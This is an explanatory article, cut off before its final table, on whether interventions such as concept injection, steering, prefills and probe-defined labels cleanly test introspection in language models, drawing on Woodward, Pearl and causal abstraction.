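# What counts as a clean intervention when testing introspection in language models

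## How introspection in language models is tested

Introspection in a language model is the ability to report on its own internal states by drawing on those states rather than guessing. Systems such as Anthropic's Claude readily give self-reports when asked, describing what they are thinking about, how confident they are, or why they preferred one answer to another. Since 2025, researchers have tested these self-reports by changing something inside a model while it runs and checking whether the report changes to match.

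How much an intervention test proves about introspection depends on whether the intervention is clean. A clean intervention changes the state that the model's report is about, and affects the report only through that state. Few of the interventions available for language models are obviously clean, and much of the dispute over whether models introspect is about what the interventions did.

### From text to the next word

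A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and it writes by repeating that step.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every token position it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. In OLMo 3 32B, the open model that Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, this vector has 5,120 entries and passes through 64 layers. At the first layer it holds little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer it holds a prediction of the next one. Multiplying the final vector by a fixed matrix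 gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The model converts the logits into probabilities, and the software uses them to pick a token, which is called sampling. At a temperature setting of 0 it always picks the top-scoring token, and at 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities. The software then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer also lets a position use information from earlier positions, but not later ones, through a mechanism called attention. The model stores what attention needs from earlier tokens (their "keys" and "values") in a cache. In ordinary use the cache only saves time, because the model would compute the same numbers again from the same text. But once a researcher has altered the activations (the numbers inside a running model), the cache contains information that the text does not determine and that a reader of the transcript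 cannot see.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the experimenters alter the model's activations during a first exchange, stop, and only then ask the model whether anything happened. Because the words of the first exchange are fixed in advance, any sign of the alteration can reach the answer only through the key-value cache.

### Why asking is not enough

Language models train on text in which people describe their own minds, so a model can learn to talk as if it introspects without doing so. Even a correct self-report is weak evidence of introspection. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" only because it learned the phrase in training.

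Modest answers are no better as evidence than confident ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly asked researchers to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model of that name, which followed in July, called its own reports unreliable 97 percent of the time in Anthropic's welfare assessment, and 74 percent of the time it added that training might explain its positive answers. The advice may be sound, but it is also a self-report that training could have produced.

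Reading a model's activations can show that an internal pattern matches the model's report, but not that the pattern affects the report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude silently thinks of a sport and then names it. A readout of the activations just before the answer showed "Soccer", and the model answered soccer. The soccer pattern might have tracked the model's choice without affecting its answer, so the researchers replaced it with an equally strong rugby pattern. The model then reported rugby.

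An intervention also gives the experimenter a known correct answer to check the model's report against. Because the experimenter chooses the concept and the prompt never mentions it, a model that names it must have got it from somewhere else.

### The injected-thoughts experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports the experiment that most later work repeats or disputes. Anthropic released a first version of the paper in October 2025. In the method, called concept injection, researchers add a vector that represents a concept to the model's activations and ask the model whether it notices.

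The vector comes first. For each of 50 test words, among them "dust", "bread" and "secrecy", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about {word}" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply. The average of the same recording over 100 other words served as a baseline. The concept vector is the difference:

$$v_c = h(c) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h(b)$$

where $h(c)$ is the recording for the concept word and $b$ runs over the baseline words. The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common and leaves what is particular to, say, bread. It would be rash to call the remainder the thought of bread and nothing else. At the recorded position the model is about to start talking about bread, and the vector may well carry some of that readiness to speak. Lindsey grants that concept vectors may have meanings for the model besides the intended one.

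The experimenter then prompts the model, posing as an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the internals of models. The experimenter tells the model that the researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and that half the trials will contain an injection about a specific word. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the experimenter asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so ..."

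On injection trials Lindsey adds the vector to the residual stream at a single layer, starting at the line break just before the words "Trial 1" and continuing through every token of the model's reply:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, v_c$$

Here $h_t$ is the residual stream at token position $t$, and $\alpha$ is the strength, which Lindsey set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. The operation is called activation steering, an older technique for pushing a model's output in some direction. Strengths are not comparable across papers. Rubin and colleagues first scale their vector to the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so a strength of 4 adds a vector four times that length. Lindsey multiplies the concept vector by the strength without rescaling it first.

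Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A trial counted as a success if the reply was coherent, claimed to notice an injected thought, and named the right concept or a closely related one. The grader failed any reply that named the concept before claiming to notice it. Steering continues while the model writes, so a model that had already written "bread" could infer from its own words that something was wrong. However, the grading instructions listed "I find myself being drawn to the idea of {word}" as an acceptable reply, which a steered model might produce without having detected anything.

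Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at strength 2 and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Strength 4 did about as well. In 100 control trials without an injection, the production models, which Anthropic offers to customers, never claimed to detect one.

Both figures are uncertain. Lindsey ran 50 trials per combination of layer and strength, so 20 percent means about ten successes, with a standard error of five or six percentage points. Picking the best combination after seeing the results also tends to inflate the success rate. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The gap between the two figures is still far too large to be due to chance.

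Most trials failed, and the type of failure varied with injection strength. At low strength, the model usually denied noticing anything, though sometimes the wording of the denial revealed the injected concept. The "ocean" vector, for example, produced "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strength, the concept dominated the reply. One model steered toward "vegetables" answered that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and stronger steering produced garbled text.

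The wording of the prompt made a large difference to the results, including the model's clean record on control trials. To check whether the model was claiming detection only as a pretext for mentioning the concept, Lindsey invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 percent of 50 trials. But when the prompt dropped the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model answered yes in 20 percent of trials with no injection and 42 percent with one, and only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested any awareness of the concept.

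### Results since then

The 20 percent figure describes a model from 2025. Anthropic has since released several generations of Claude, but no comparable detection rate for its 2026 models appears to be public. The closest result comes from a variant of the test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers prefilled the opening of the model's reply, so that it already claimed to have detected a thought and the model only had to name it. With no injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". When the researchers injected a concept into the user's message, the model named it in most trials. Because the researchers had supplied the claim of detection, this variant tests whether the model can identify an injected concept, but not whether it can detect that an injection occurred.

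Work on open models measures detecting an injection separately from naming the injected concept, and has mostly found that models can do the first without reliably doing the second. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, define the detection rate as the probability that a model reports an injection when there is one, and the false positive rate as the probability that it reports one when there is none. They credit a model with introspective awareness only if its detection rate exceeds its false positive rate. In Google's Gemma 3 27B at strength 2, the detection rate was 10.8 percent and the false positive rate was zero. The model both detected the injection and correctly named the concept in 4.6 percent of trials, which is the figure to compare with Opus 4.1's 20 percent. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*,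 likewise found that models can notice a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes an extreme case among models that also take images. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61 percent of concept injections and gave no false alarms when nothing was injected, but it named the concept in only 3.3 percent of trials. When it was simply asked for the first word that came to mind under the same steering, it produced the concept 8.7 percent of the time.

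Training affects these rates as much as the choice of model does. Before Gemma was trained to be an assistant, it claimed an injection in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. The assistant version made no false claims but detected only 10.8 percent of injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 percent and false positives to 7.3 percent. A low detection rate may therefore reflect a trained habit of denying inner states more than an inability to register them.

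Success with words like "bread" does not carry over to every kind of state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected pain states that changed a model's behaviour and remained readable at the point where its answer formed. No way of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

### What a report must satisfy

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The first is accuracy, which requires the model's description of its internal state to be true. In the injection experiment, researchers can check only whether the model is right that a concept was injected and whether it names the right one, not added details such as the thought feeling "overly intense".

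Internality, the third requirement on Lindsey's list, means that the state must influence the report inside the model, not through words the model has already written. The grader's rule about order serves to exclude replies that fail this requirement. In one such reply, under the "amphitheaters" vector, the model denied any injection, wrote the word by accident, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

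The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to meet. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The answer is accurate, but the model had not registered anything about its own state before producing the word. Lindsey's criterion requires the model to represent the fact that it has the thought before or while it reports it. The yes-or-no question is meant to elicit such a representation, since stimulating a model toward "bread" does not in itself make it more likely to say "yes". Lindsey regards the evidence as indirect and does not claim to have shown that the representation exists.

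The second criterion, grounding, requires that "if the internal state were different, the description would change accordingly." Even an accurate transcript can't establish this, because it doesn't show what the model would have said in a different state. Concept injection is meant to provide that comparison by running the same prompt with and without the vector. The comparison shows that adding the vector changes the answer, but not whether the answer depends on the state it describes. For example, a vector that also made the model more agreeable would produce more claims of detection without any introspection. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions. Other side effects require other checks, and the case for grounding is only as strong as the evidence that the injection changed the right state and affected the answer through it.

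## What makes a manipulation an intervention

The claim that a model's report depends on its internal state is a causal claim. Under interventionism, a theory of what causal claims mean, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. In *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry*, the philosopher James Woodward counts a change to X as an intervention only if any resulting change in Y comes about only through X.

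The theory requires only one intervention that changes Y. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* gives the example of a car with a dead battery. Filling the tank won't start it, but fuel is still a cause of the car's starting because it makes a difference when the battery is charged. Similarly, a model that misses most injected thoughts may still give reports that depend on its internal states under favourable conditions, such as at one layer and one strength. Its low success rate shows that the link is unreliable but doesn't show that it is absent.

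### Woodward's four conditions

Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) sets four conditions that a manipulation, I, must meet to be an intervention on X with respect to Y.

1. I causes X. A doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient who throws the pills away has not changed what the patient takes, so the patient's recovery is no evidence about the drug.
2. I overrides the other causes of X. Social status may affect both how much wine people drink and how healthy their hearts are. In Eberhardt's example, an experimenter assigns people at random to drink wine or not, and status then has no influence on who drinks.
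3. I affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all. Patients who take a useless pill may recover faster because they expect it to work. The experimenter changed who took the pill, and recovery followed, but not because of anything in the pill.
4. I is independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route outside X. Low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. Suppose an experimenter moves the barometer's needle by hand but looks up the air pressure first, and pushes the needle down when the pressure is low. Storms will follow low readings even though the needle has no effect on the weather. Choosing the needle's position at random would remove the coincidence.

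The placebo and barometer examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. The entry's own list of conditions also requires the intervention I to leave Y's other causes unchanged.

Because the conditions mention Y, the same manipulation can be an intervention with respect to one effect and not another. A pill that raises patients' hopes is a poor test of whether the drug cures them, but a good test of whether the drug enters their blood. Likewise, an injection could be a clean test of whether a model notices a disturbance but a bad test of whether it recognizes a thought of bread.

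X and Y must also be distinct. Baumgartner points out in *The Logical Form of Interventionism* that nobody can intervene on a variable with respect to itself, since no surgical change to X could leave X unchanged. If the "bread" vector is mostly a readiness to say "bread", then asking whether that state causes the model to say "bread" is close to asking whether a variable causes itself.

All four conditions rely on causal notions, so they can't define causation in terms of something simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but argues that the account is still informative, because an experimenter can check the conditions without knowing in advance whether X causes Y. The experimenter still needs to know what I affects besides X. In drug trials, much of that knowledge comes from long experience with placebos, but researchers who steer language models have far less evidence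 to draw on.

### Pearl's "do" operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl expresses a similar idea in equations. His causal models have one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes. The operation $do(X = x)$ replaces the equation for X with $X = x$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. Solving the new set of equations gives the probability distribution of Y after the change, written $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$.

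The distribution of Y when an intervention sets X to x can differ from $P(Y \mid X = x)$, the distribution of Y given that someone observed the value x. Observing a low barometer reading raises the probability of a storm, but forcing the needle down doesn't affect the weather. Similarly, reading a "soccer" pattern in Claude's activations is an observation, while replacing it with a rugby pattern is an intervention.

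Pearl's do-operator has no side effects by definition, but Woodward's I is an event in the world, such as a doctor handing over a pill, and may well have them. An experimenter who describes a procedure with "do" therefore claims that it changes X and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged.

That assertion is easy to defend for a single number inside a model. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained language models to report the activation of one neuron through a small added output layer rather than in words. To test the reports, they replaced the activation $a$ with a random value $v$, written $do(a = v)$, and checked whether the report matched $v$. The software changes that one number, and any later changes result from it. If a model reports natural values correctly but ignores the replacements, it must be basing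 its reports on something other than the activation, which is an example of causal bypassing.

A thought about bread is harder to set. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that the small parts of a neural network can be measured and manipulated with perfect precision, unlike those of a brain or an economy. But researchers think that networks spread each concept across many neurons, which overlap with the neurons for other concepts. Writing $do(\text{thought} = \text{bread})$ assumes that someone has already worked out which combination of numbers is the thought.

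### Hard and soft interventions

Pearl's do-operator describes a hard intervention, which sets a variable and cuts it off from its usual causes. A soft intervention shifts the variable while those causes keep acting. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with income. Assigning people incomes at random would be a hard intervention. Giving everyone in one group an extra $10,000 a year would be a soft one, because education and family background would still affect each person's income.

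Hard interventions support stronger conclusions. When an experimenter sets X at random, any remaining correlation between X and Y can't be due to a common cause or to Y causing X. The experimenter also knows exactly what values X took. But a hard intervention hides whatever normally determines X. If A and B both normally cause X, an experimenter who sets X can no longer see the influence of either.

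A soft intervention preserves that influence, but it also leaves common causes in place. After the extra $10,000, people with higher incomes may still be healthier only because of their backgrounds. To learn whether income affects health, the experimenter has to compare people who received the money with similar people who did not. Woodward accepts such inferences, provided that the manipulation affects the outcome only through the variable it changes. But Eberhardt points out that the 2003 definition, read strictly, allows only hard interventions, because a soft one does not override the other causes of X.

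The comparison that a soft intervention needs is easy to make with a language model, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the added vector. Apart from random sampling, everything else that affects the answer starts out the same, so no common cause can explain a difference. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this design in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They added a concept vector at one of ten labelled positions in a prompt, or at none, keeping the text identical in the paired runs, and asked the model which position was affected. They took the answer from the logits for its first token, so nothing the model had already written could influence it.

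Failing to override the other causes of X is therefore a smaller problem for steering than the strict definition suggests. But the researcher no longer knows what state results. Just as an extra $10,000 means more to someone who earns $15,000 than to someone who earns $150,000, a bread vector may have a different effect on a model that is reading a recipe than on one that is reading a contract. Comparing different models is even harder. Eberhardt observes that two hard interventions are the same if they set the same value, but there is no such general standard for soft interventions on different systems.

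Eberhardt and Scheines report an argument by the philosopher John Campbell, who doubts that anyone can perform a hard intervention on a human mental state. A belief induced in a person will still depend on that person's earlier beliefs and experiences. If it doesn't, it is questionable whether the believer is still the same subject. Software can overwrite an activation in a language model whatever the input was, which removes the first obstacle. A version of the second remains, because the new state may be one that the model would never have reached by itself.

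### Classifying the manipulations

Steering a model by adding a vector to its residual stream is a soft intervention, because the new activation is the one the model computed from its input plus the vector. Zou and colleagues scale the vector to the length of the activation they add it to, so the input also affects the size of the change. Geiger and colleagues have a separate category, "interventionals", for changes that build a variable's new rule out of its old one, and this includes steering. Unlike a hard intervention, steering has a further effect when repeated. Adding 5 to an activation twice raises it by 10, while setting it to 5 twice leaves it at 5.

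Replacing an activation is a hard intervention. Zou and colleagues copied the outputs of selected attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, from a run without an injected vector into a run with one. The copied values replaced whatever those heads had computed. The intervention is hard only for those heads' outputs. The residual stream they write to still receives contributions from every other part of the model, so it still depends on the input.

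A prefill is a hard intervention on a token because it places a word in the model's turn regardless of what the model would have written. The model then processes that word like any other, so the word affects the model's internal states only by being read. The prefill is not a hard intervention on an intention to write the word, since the model may never have had one.

A logit edit changes the last variable before sampling. It is soft if the researcher adds something to a token's score and hard if the researcher sets the score to a fixed value. In both cases, the layers have already run at that position, and the edit affects later positions only through the sampled token. An edit can therefore make a model say "yes" without changing any of the internal states that led to the answer.

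### A worked example

Suppose that an injection changes two things in a model: the state S that the report is supposed to be about, and a general tendency B to say yes. Both affect the report. Let I be 1 when there is an injection and 0 when there is none, and let R be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" when the experimenter asks whether the model detects an injected thought. With invented numbers, the equations might be:

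$$S = 2I, \qquad B = 3I, \qquad R = -4 + 0.5\,S + B$$

Without an injection, R is −4, which makes the probability of "yes" 1.8 percent if those are the only two possible answers. With one, S is 2 and B is 3, so R is −4 + 1 + 3 = 0, and the probability is 50 percent. The total effect of the injection on R is the difference between the two runs:

$$R_{I=1} - R_{I=0} = 0 - (-4) = 4$$

We can find how much of the effect goes through each path by multiplying the coefficients along it, as Woodward does for a similar pair of equations. The path through S contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the path through B contributes 3 × 1 = 3, so three quarters of the effect does not go through the state that the model is supposedly reporting.

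The experimenter sees only the total effect. Suppose a second model follows $R = -4 + 2S$, so that its tendency to say yes plays no part in the answer. Its score also rises from −4 to 0, and its rate of "yes" answers from 1.8 to 50 percent, but the whole effect goes through S. Running more trials would measure the total effect more precisely without separating the two cases.

Separating them takes a second intervention. If the experimenter could inject the concept while holding B at 0, R would be −3 in the first model and 0 in the second, but this requires finding and controlling B inside the language model. An easier option is to inject the same vector while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions, as Lindsey did. In the first model, this would reveal a push of 3 toward "yes" if B has the same weight for every question.

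Even then, the split depends on how the experimenter measures it. These are the values of R in the first model, with the probability of "yes" in brackets:

| | S = 0 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | −4 (1.8%) | −3 (4.7%) |
| B = 3 | −1 (26.9%) | 0 (50%) |

The experiment shows only the top left and bottom right cells. Moving S from 0 to 2 always adds 1 to the score, but it raises the probability by about 3 percentage points when B is 0 and about 23 when B is 3. The probability is not a linear function of the score, and in non-linear systems the effect of one cause depends on the values of the others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A question such as "How much of the 50 percent detection rate is introspection?" may therefore have no single answer.

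The experimenter could also make the opposite error and miss a real dependence. If the injection made the model slightly less inclined to say yes, so that $B = -I$, the path through B would contribute −1 and exactly cancel the 1 from S. The experimenter would see no effect, even though the report depended on the state. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation could make a real dependence look weak.

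### Where introspection experiments can fail

Some doubts about introspection experiments concern whether the manipulation changed the target state at all. Woodward describes a hypothetical trial in which official postcards that threaten fines raise jury turnout in one county. The researchers think they are testing "enforcement messages", but when they send the same threat there without the court's seal, turnout does not change. Similarly, a vector that a researcher calls "bread" may change something other than the state the report is about. Logit edits more clearly fail to change the target state, because they are made after the layers have run. Prefills can also fail to change it, if the report is supposed to be about what the model intended before the prefilled word appeared.

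A manipulation may also affect the report without going through the target state. A fat-handed manipulation does this by changing other causes of the report as well. The injection in the worked example, for instance, makes the model more likely to say yes. The model might also react to the strangeness of the altered activations, which would undermine a claim that it had recognized the concept, but not a claim that it had noticed something odd. With a prefill, the model can simply read the word. When a report produced in one of these ways happens to be accurate, the result is called causal bypassing.

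An injection can also mislead even when it affects the report only through the target state. Strong steering may put a model into a state that no ordinary text produces. The model's report could depend on that state even if its everyday self-reports depend on no internal state of that kind. A clean intervention therefore shows only what happens in the circumstances of the experiment. Woodward uses the term "stability" for whether a causal relationship continues to hold in other circumstances.

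## Which internal state a self-report is about

Whether an intervention is clean depends on which state the report is supposed to be about, and introspection experiments often leave this open. In Lindsey's experiment, injecting the "bread" vector makes both "yes" and "bread" correct answers, but "yes" reports that the model was tampered with, while "bread" reports which concept is active. Either can be true without the other, since a user can activate the concept just by mentioning bread, and a researcher can tamper with the model by adding a vector of random numbers, without injecting any particular concept.

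### Candidate targets

Suppose a researcher adds a "bread" vector to the third of ten sentences in a prompt. This alters the model's activations and makes the concept of bread active at a particular place and strength. To test whether the model can report one of these properties, the researcher has to vary it and hold the others fixed. Replacing the bread vector with an "ocean" vector of the same length, at the same place, changes the concept but not how much the activations are altered. A general tendency to say "yes" would not help the model tell the two concepts apart.

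Some reports are about what the model intended, such as whether it meant to write a word that appears in its reply. To change that intention, the researcher has to alter activations from before the word appeared.

Researchers can also define a target with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. The probe scores each activation, and the target is whether the score is high.

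| Question put to the model | Target variable | Manipulation that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you detect an injected thought?" | Whether someone altered the activations | Adding a vector on some trials and not on others |
| "What is the injected thought about?" | Which concept is active | Swapping one concept vector for another of the same length |
| "Which sentence did the injection affect?" | Where the concept is active | Moving the same vector to another sentence |
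| "How active is this neuron?" | The size of one activation | Replacing the activation with a random value |
| "Did you mean to write that word?" | What the model intended before the word appeared | Altering earlier activations and leaving the word in place |
| "Is this sentence's label 0 or 1?" | Whether a probe's score is high | Moving the activation along the probe's direction and keeping the sentence |

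Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in an experiment with only normal and steered trials, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone altered it. A correct "yes" could therefore be a report that the state was altered or that it is unusual.

### When a direction counts as a variable

The software records whether a researcher tampered with a model, where, and by how much, but these are facts about what the researcher did. The statement that the concept of bread is active is a claim about the model, and it is true only if something in the network plays the role of that concept. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network contains a variable that plays such a role. Under this theory, a simple algorithm describes the network if interventions on the two have matching effects.

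The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Researchers guess that it adds the first two, stores the result as S, and then adds the third. They also guess that one particular hidden neuron holds S. They can test this in three steps:

1. Run the network on 1, 3 and 5. The output is 9, and S should be 4.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. The output is 15, and S should be 9.
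3. Run it on 1, 3 and 5 again, but overwrite the neuron with its value from the second run.

If the neuron holds S, the network should now output 9 + 5 = 14. If it held the third number instead, the output would be 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, and if it played no part in the calculation, the output would stay at 9. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

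Because networks spread concepts across many neurons, Geiger and colleagues let the researcher rotate the space of activations first, so that a variable can be a direction rather than a single neuron. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the swap is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\cdot u\big)\,u$$

where $h_{\text{base}}$ comes from the run that the researcher is altering and $h_{\text{source}}$ from the other run. The new activation has the source run's value along $u$ and is otherwise unchanged. A method called distributed alignment search finds suitable directions by adjusting the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

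*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that had learned to take two pairs of objects and judge whether both pairs matched or both differed. Researchers could find no set of neurons that stood for "the first pair matches", but they found that variable once they rotated the activations.

A concept vector can steer the model without passing this test. Geiger and colleagues observe that steering can act on a part of the network that has the same value for every input. An interchange intervention there would change nothing, because the value is the same in both runs. So a bread vector can make a model talk about bread even if the model does not use that direction to represent bread.

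Researchers also need evidence from behaviour other than the self-report before they can treat a direction as the report's target. If swapping the bread direction changed only the answer to "What are you thinking about?", the direction might simply make the model more likely to say "bread". If the swap also changed which ingredients the model listed for a recipe, the direction would be a state that the report could be about. Geiger, Harding and Icard give three conditions for a state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can be wrong.

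*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm does not by itself show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

### Whether any algorithm fits any network

The search for a matching variable can also succeed too easily. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that researchers who allow any reversible mapping between activations and variables, however contorted, can align almost any algorithm with any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes that:

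- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart;
- every layer has some setting that produces each possible output;
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models.

The theorem holds because the mapping can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. If an activation contains the whole input, a flexible enough mapping can compute the algorithm's variable from it, change the variable, and then find an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

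The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences with two names. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm had one inner variable, the order of the names. With a non-linear mapping, they reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the mapping cannot have revealed how they solved the task.

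One reply is to require that the mapping work on new cases. The mappings in this experiment worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from training. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem, and even that the network "implements" the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour nobody has observed yet. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method, the same method should work for pairs of arrows, but a mapping fitted to the shapes and faces may not predict anything about how the child compares arrows.

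Another reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and during training their accuracy followed a similar trend to the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues suggest this restriction if there is reason to believe the network encodes the variable linearly.

But linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model in which one direction records the gender of a sentence's subject and affects nothing, while another, the number direction, controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Let the gender value be −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", so the two runs differ by 2 along the gender direction. Let $u$ lie halfway between the gender and number directions, at 45 degrees to each. By the formula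 above, the swap then moves the activation by 1 along each direction. If that is enough to change "is" to "are", gender will seem to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. They also report such "parasite features" in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

A bread vector could have a similar structure if one part of it tracks whether the text is about bread and a separate part makes the model more likely to say "bread". Researchers usually make concept vectors by subtracting averages rather than by searching for whatever passes an intervention test. This makes a fluke less likely, but the resulting vector can still contain both parts.

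### Labels that the text gives away

Defining the target as whatever a probe measures seems to avoid these difficulties. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They borrowed it from neurofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

Ji-An and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on first-person sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. For each sentence, they averaged the residual stream at one layer over the tokens and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labelled the sentence 0 or 1 depending on which side of a cutoff this value fell. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. Because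 the labels came from the model's own activations, the researchers counted correct answers as reports of those activations.

Ji-An and colleagues used logistic regression to find the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. They also used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, next most, and so on. Accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the morality direction and higher for the early principal components than for the later ones, but it stayed well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. They concluded that models can monitor some of their internal activity, within a "metacognitive space" much smaller than the full space of activations.

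But the activations depend on the sentence, so a model could work out from the examples that 1 means wrongdoing and then label the next sentence just by reading it, as a person could.

#### Privileged access

The experiment would be better evidence of introspection if the task required privileged access, meaning access to information about a model's states that nobody can recover from its input or output alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You can tell you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your expression or what you say.

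Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because anyone with a copy of the model and its input could compute every activation that the text determines. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a criterion that takes computation into account. As Singh and colleagues describe that criterion, a model's self-reports must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

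Song and colleagues tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature. A model wrote a sentence and judged whether its temperature was high or low, and other models made the same judgment about the writer from that sentence. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models. This is unsurprising because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its logits, so the model's only evidence is the text, which the other models can read too.

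#### The input-only probes

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested whether Ji-An and colleagues' task required privileged access. For the principal components, they trained linear probes on the average of each sentence's input embeddings, the token vectors before the first layer. These probes did not use the activations that defined the labels. When trained on as many sentences as the model had examples, from 100 to 400, they matched or beat the model's accuracy. The same held for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

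For the morality direction, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe. The new probe still defined a direction, and a model with full access to its activations could in principle report where they fell along that direction. But the direction no longer corresponded to anything in the sentences' meaning. Accuracy fell from well above chance to near the majority baseline, the score for always giving the more common label.

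The two controls show that a model could have produced the original results without consulting its activations as such, but they don't show that models lack privileged access. A model might fail on the shuffled labels because a meaningless direction is hard to learn from examples, even if its activations are available to it. Singh and colleagues had also fitted the probes to fewer sentences than the activations have dimensions, so many directions would have fitted equally well. When they repeated the test with enough sentences, on a version of Qwen 2.5 that accepts longer prompts, accuracy was again high on the original labels and low on the shuffled ones.

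Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations by writing sentences that would earn a given label, and the same doubt applies here. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes choosing sentences by access to one's own activations from choosing them by what the conversation reveals about the scores, which another model could do just as well.

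#### Belief Dominance

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked models to report something closer to a belief. Their prompts contradicted facts the models had learned. One prompt contained the statement that George Auriol worked in London, followed by a question about where he worked, to which the correct answer was Paris.

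The researchers measured the strength of each answer with a score called Belief Dominance. They saved the model's activations at every layer and token while it replied. They then replaced the x in a second prompt, "Sure, I will tell you about x", with each saved activation and let the model continue. The Belief Dominance of the answer "Paris", for example, is the share of saved activations that made the model mention Paris. They sorted the scores into three levels, showed the model 30 examples, and asked it to predict the level for new prompts.

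Singh and colleagues again trained probes on input embeddings, this time using only two names per probe. One probe used the subject and the false answer (George Auriol and London), and the other used the correct and false answers (Paris and London). Neither received the rest of the prompt, so their inputs gave no sign that it contained a contradiction. The table gives the percentage of levels predicted correctly.

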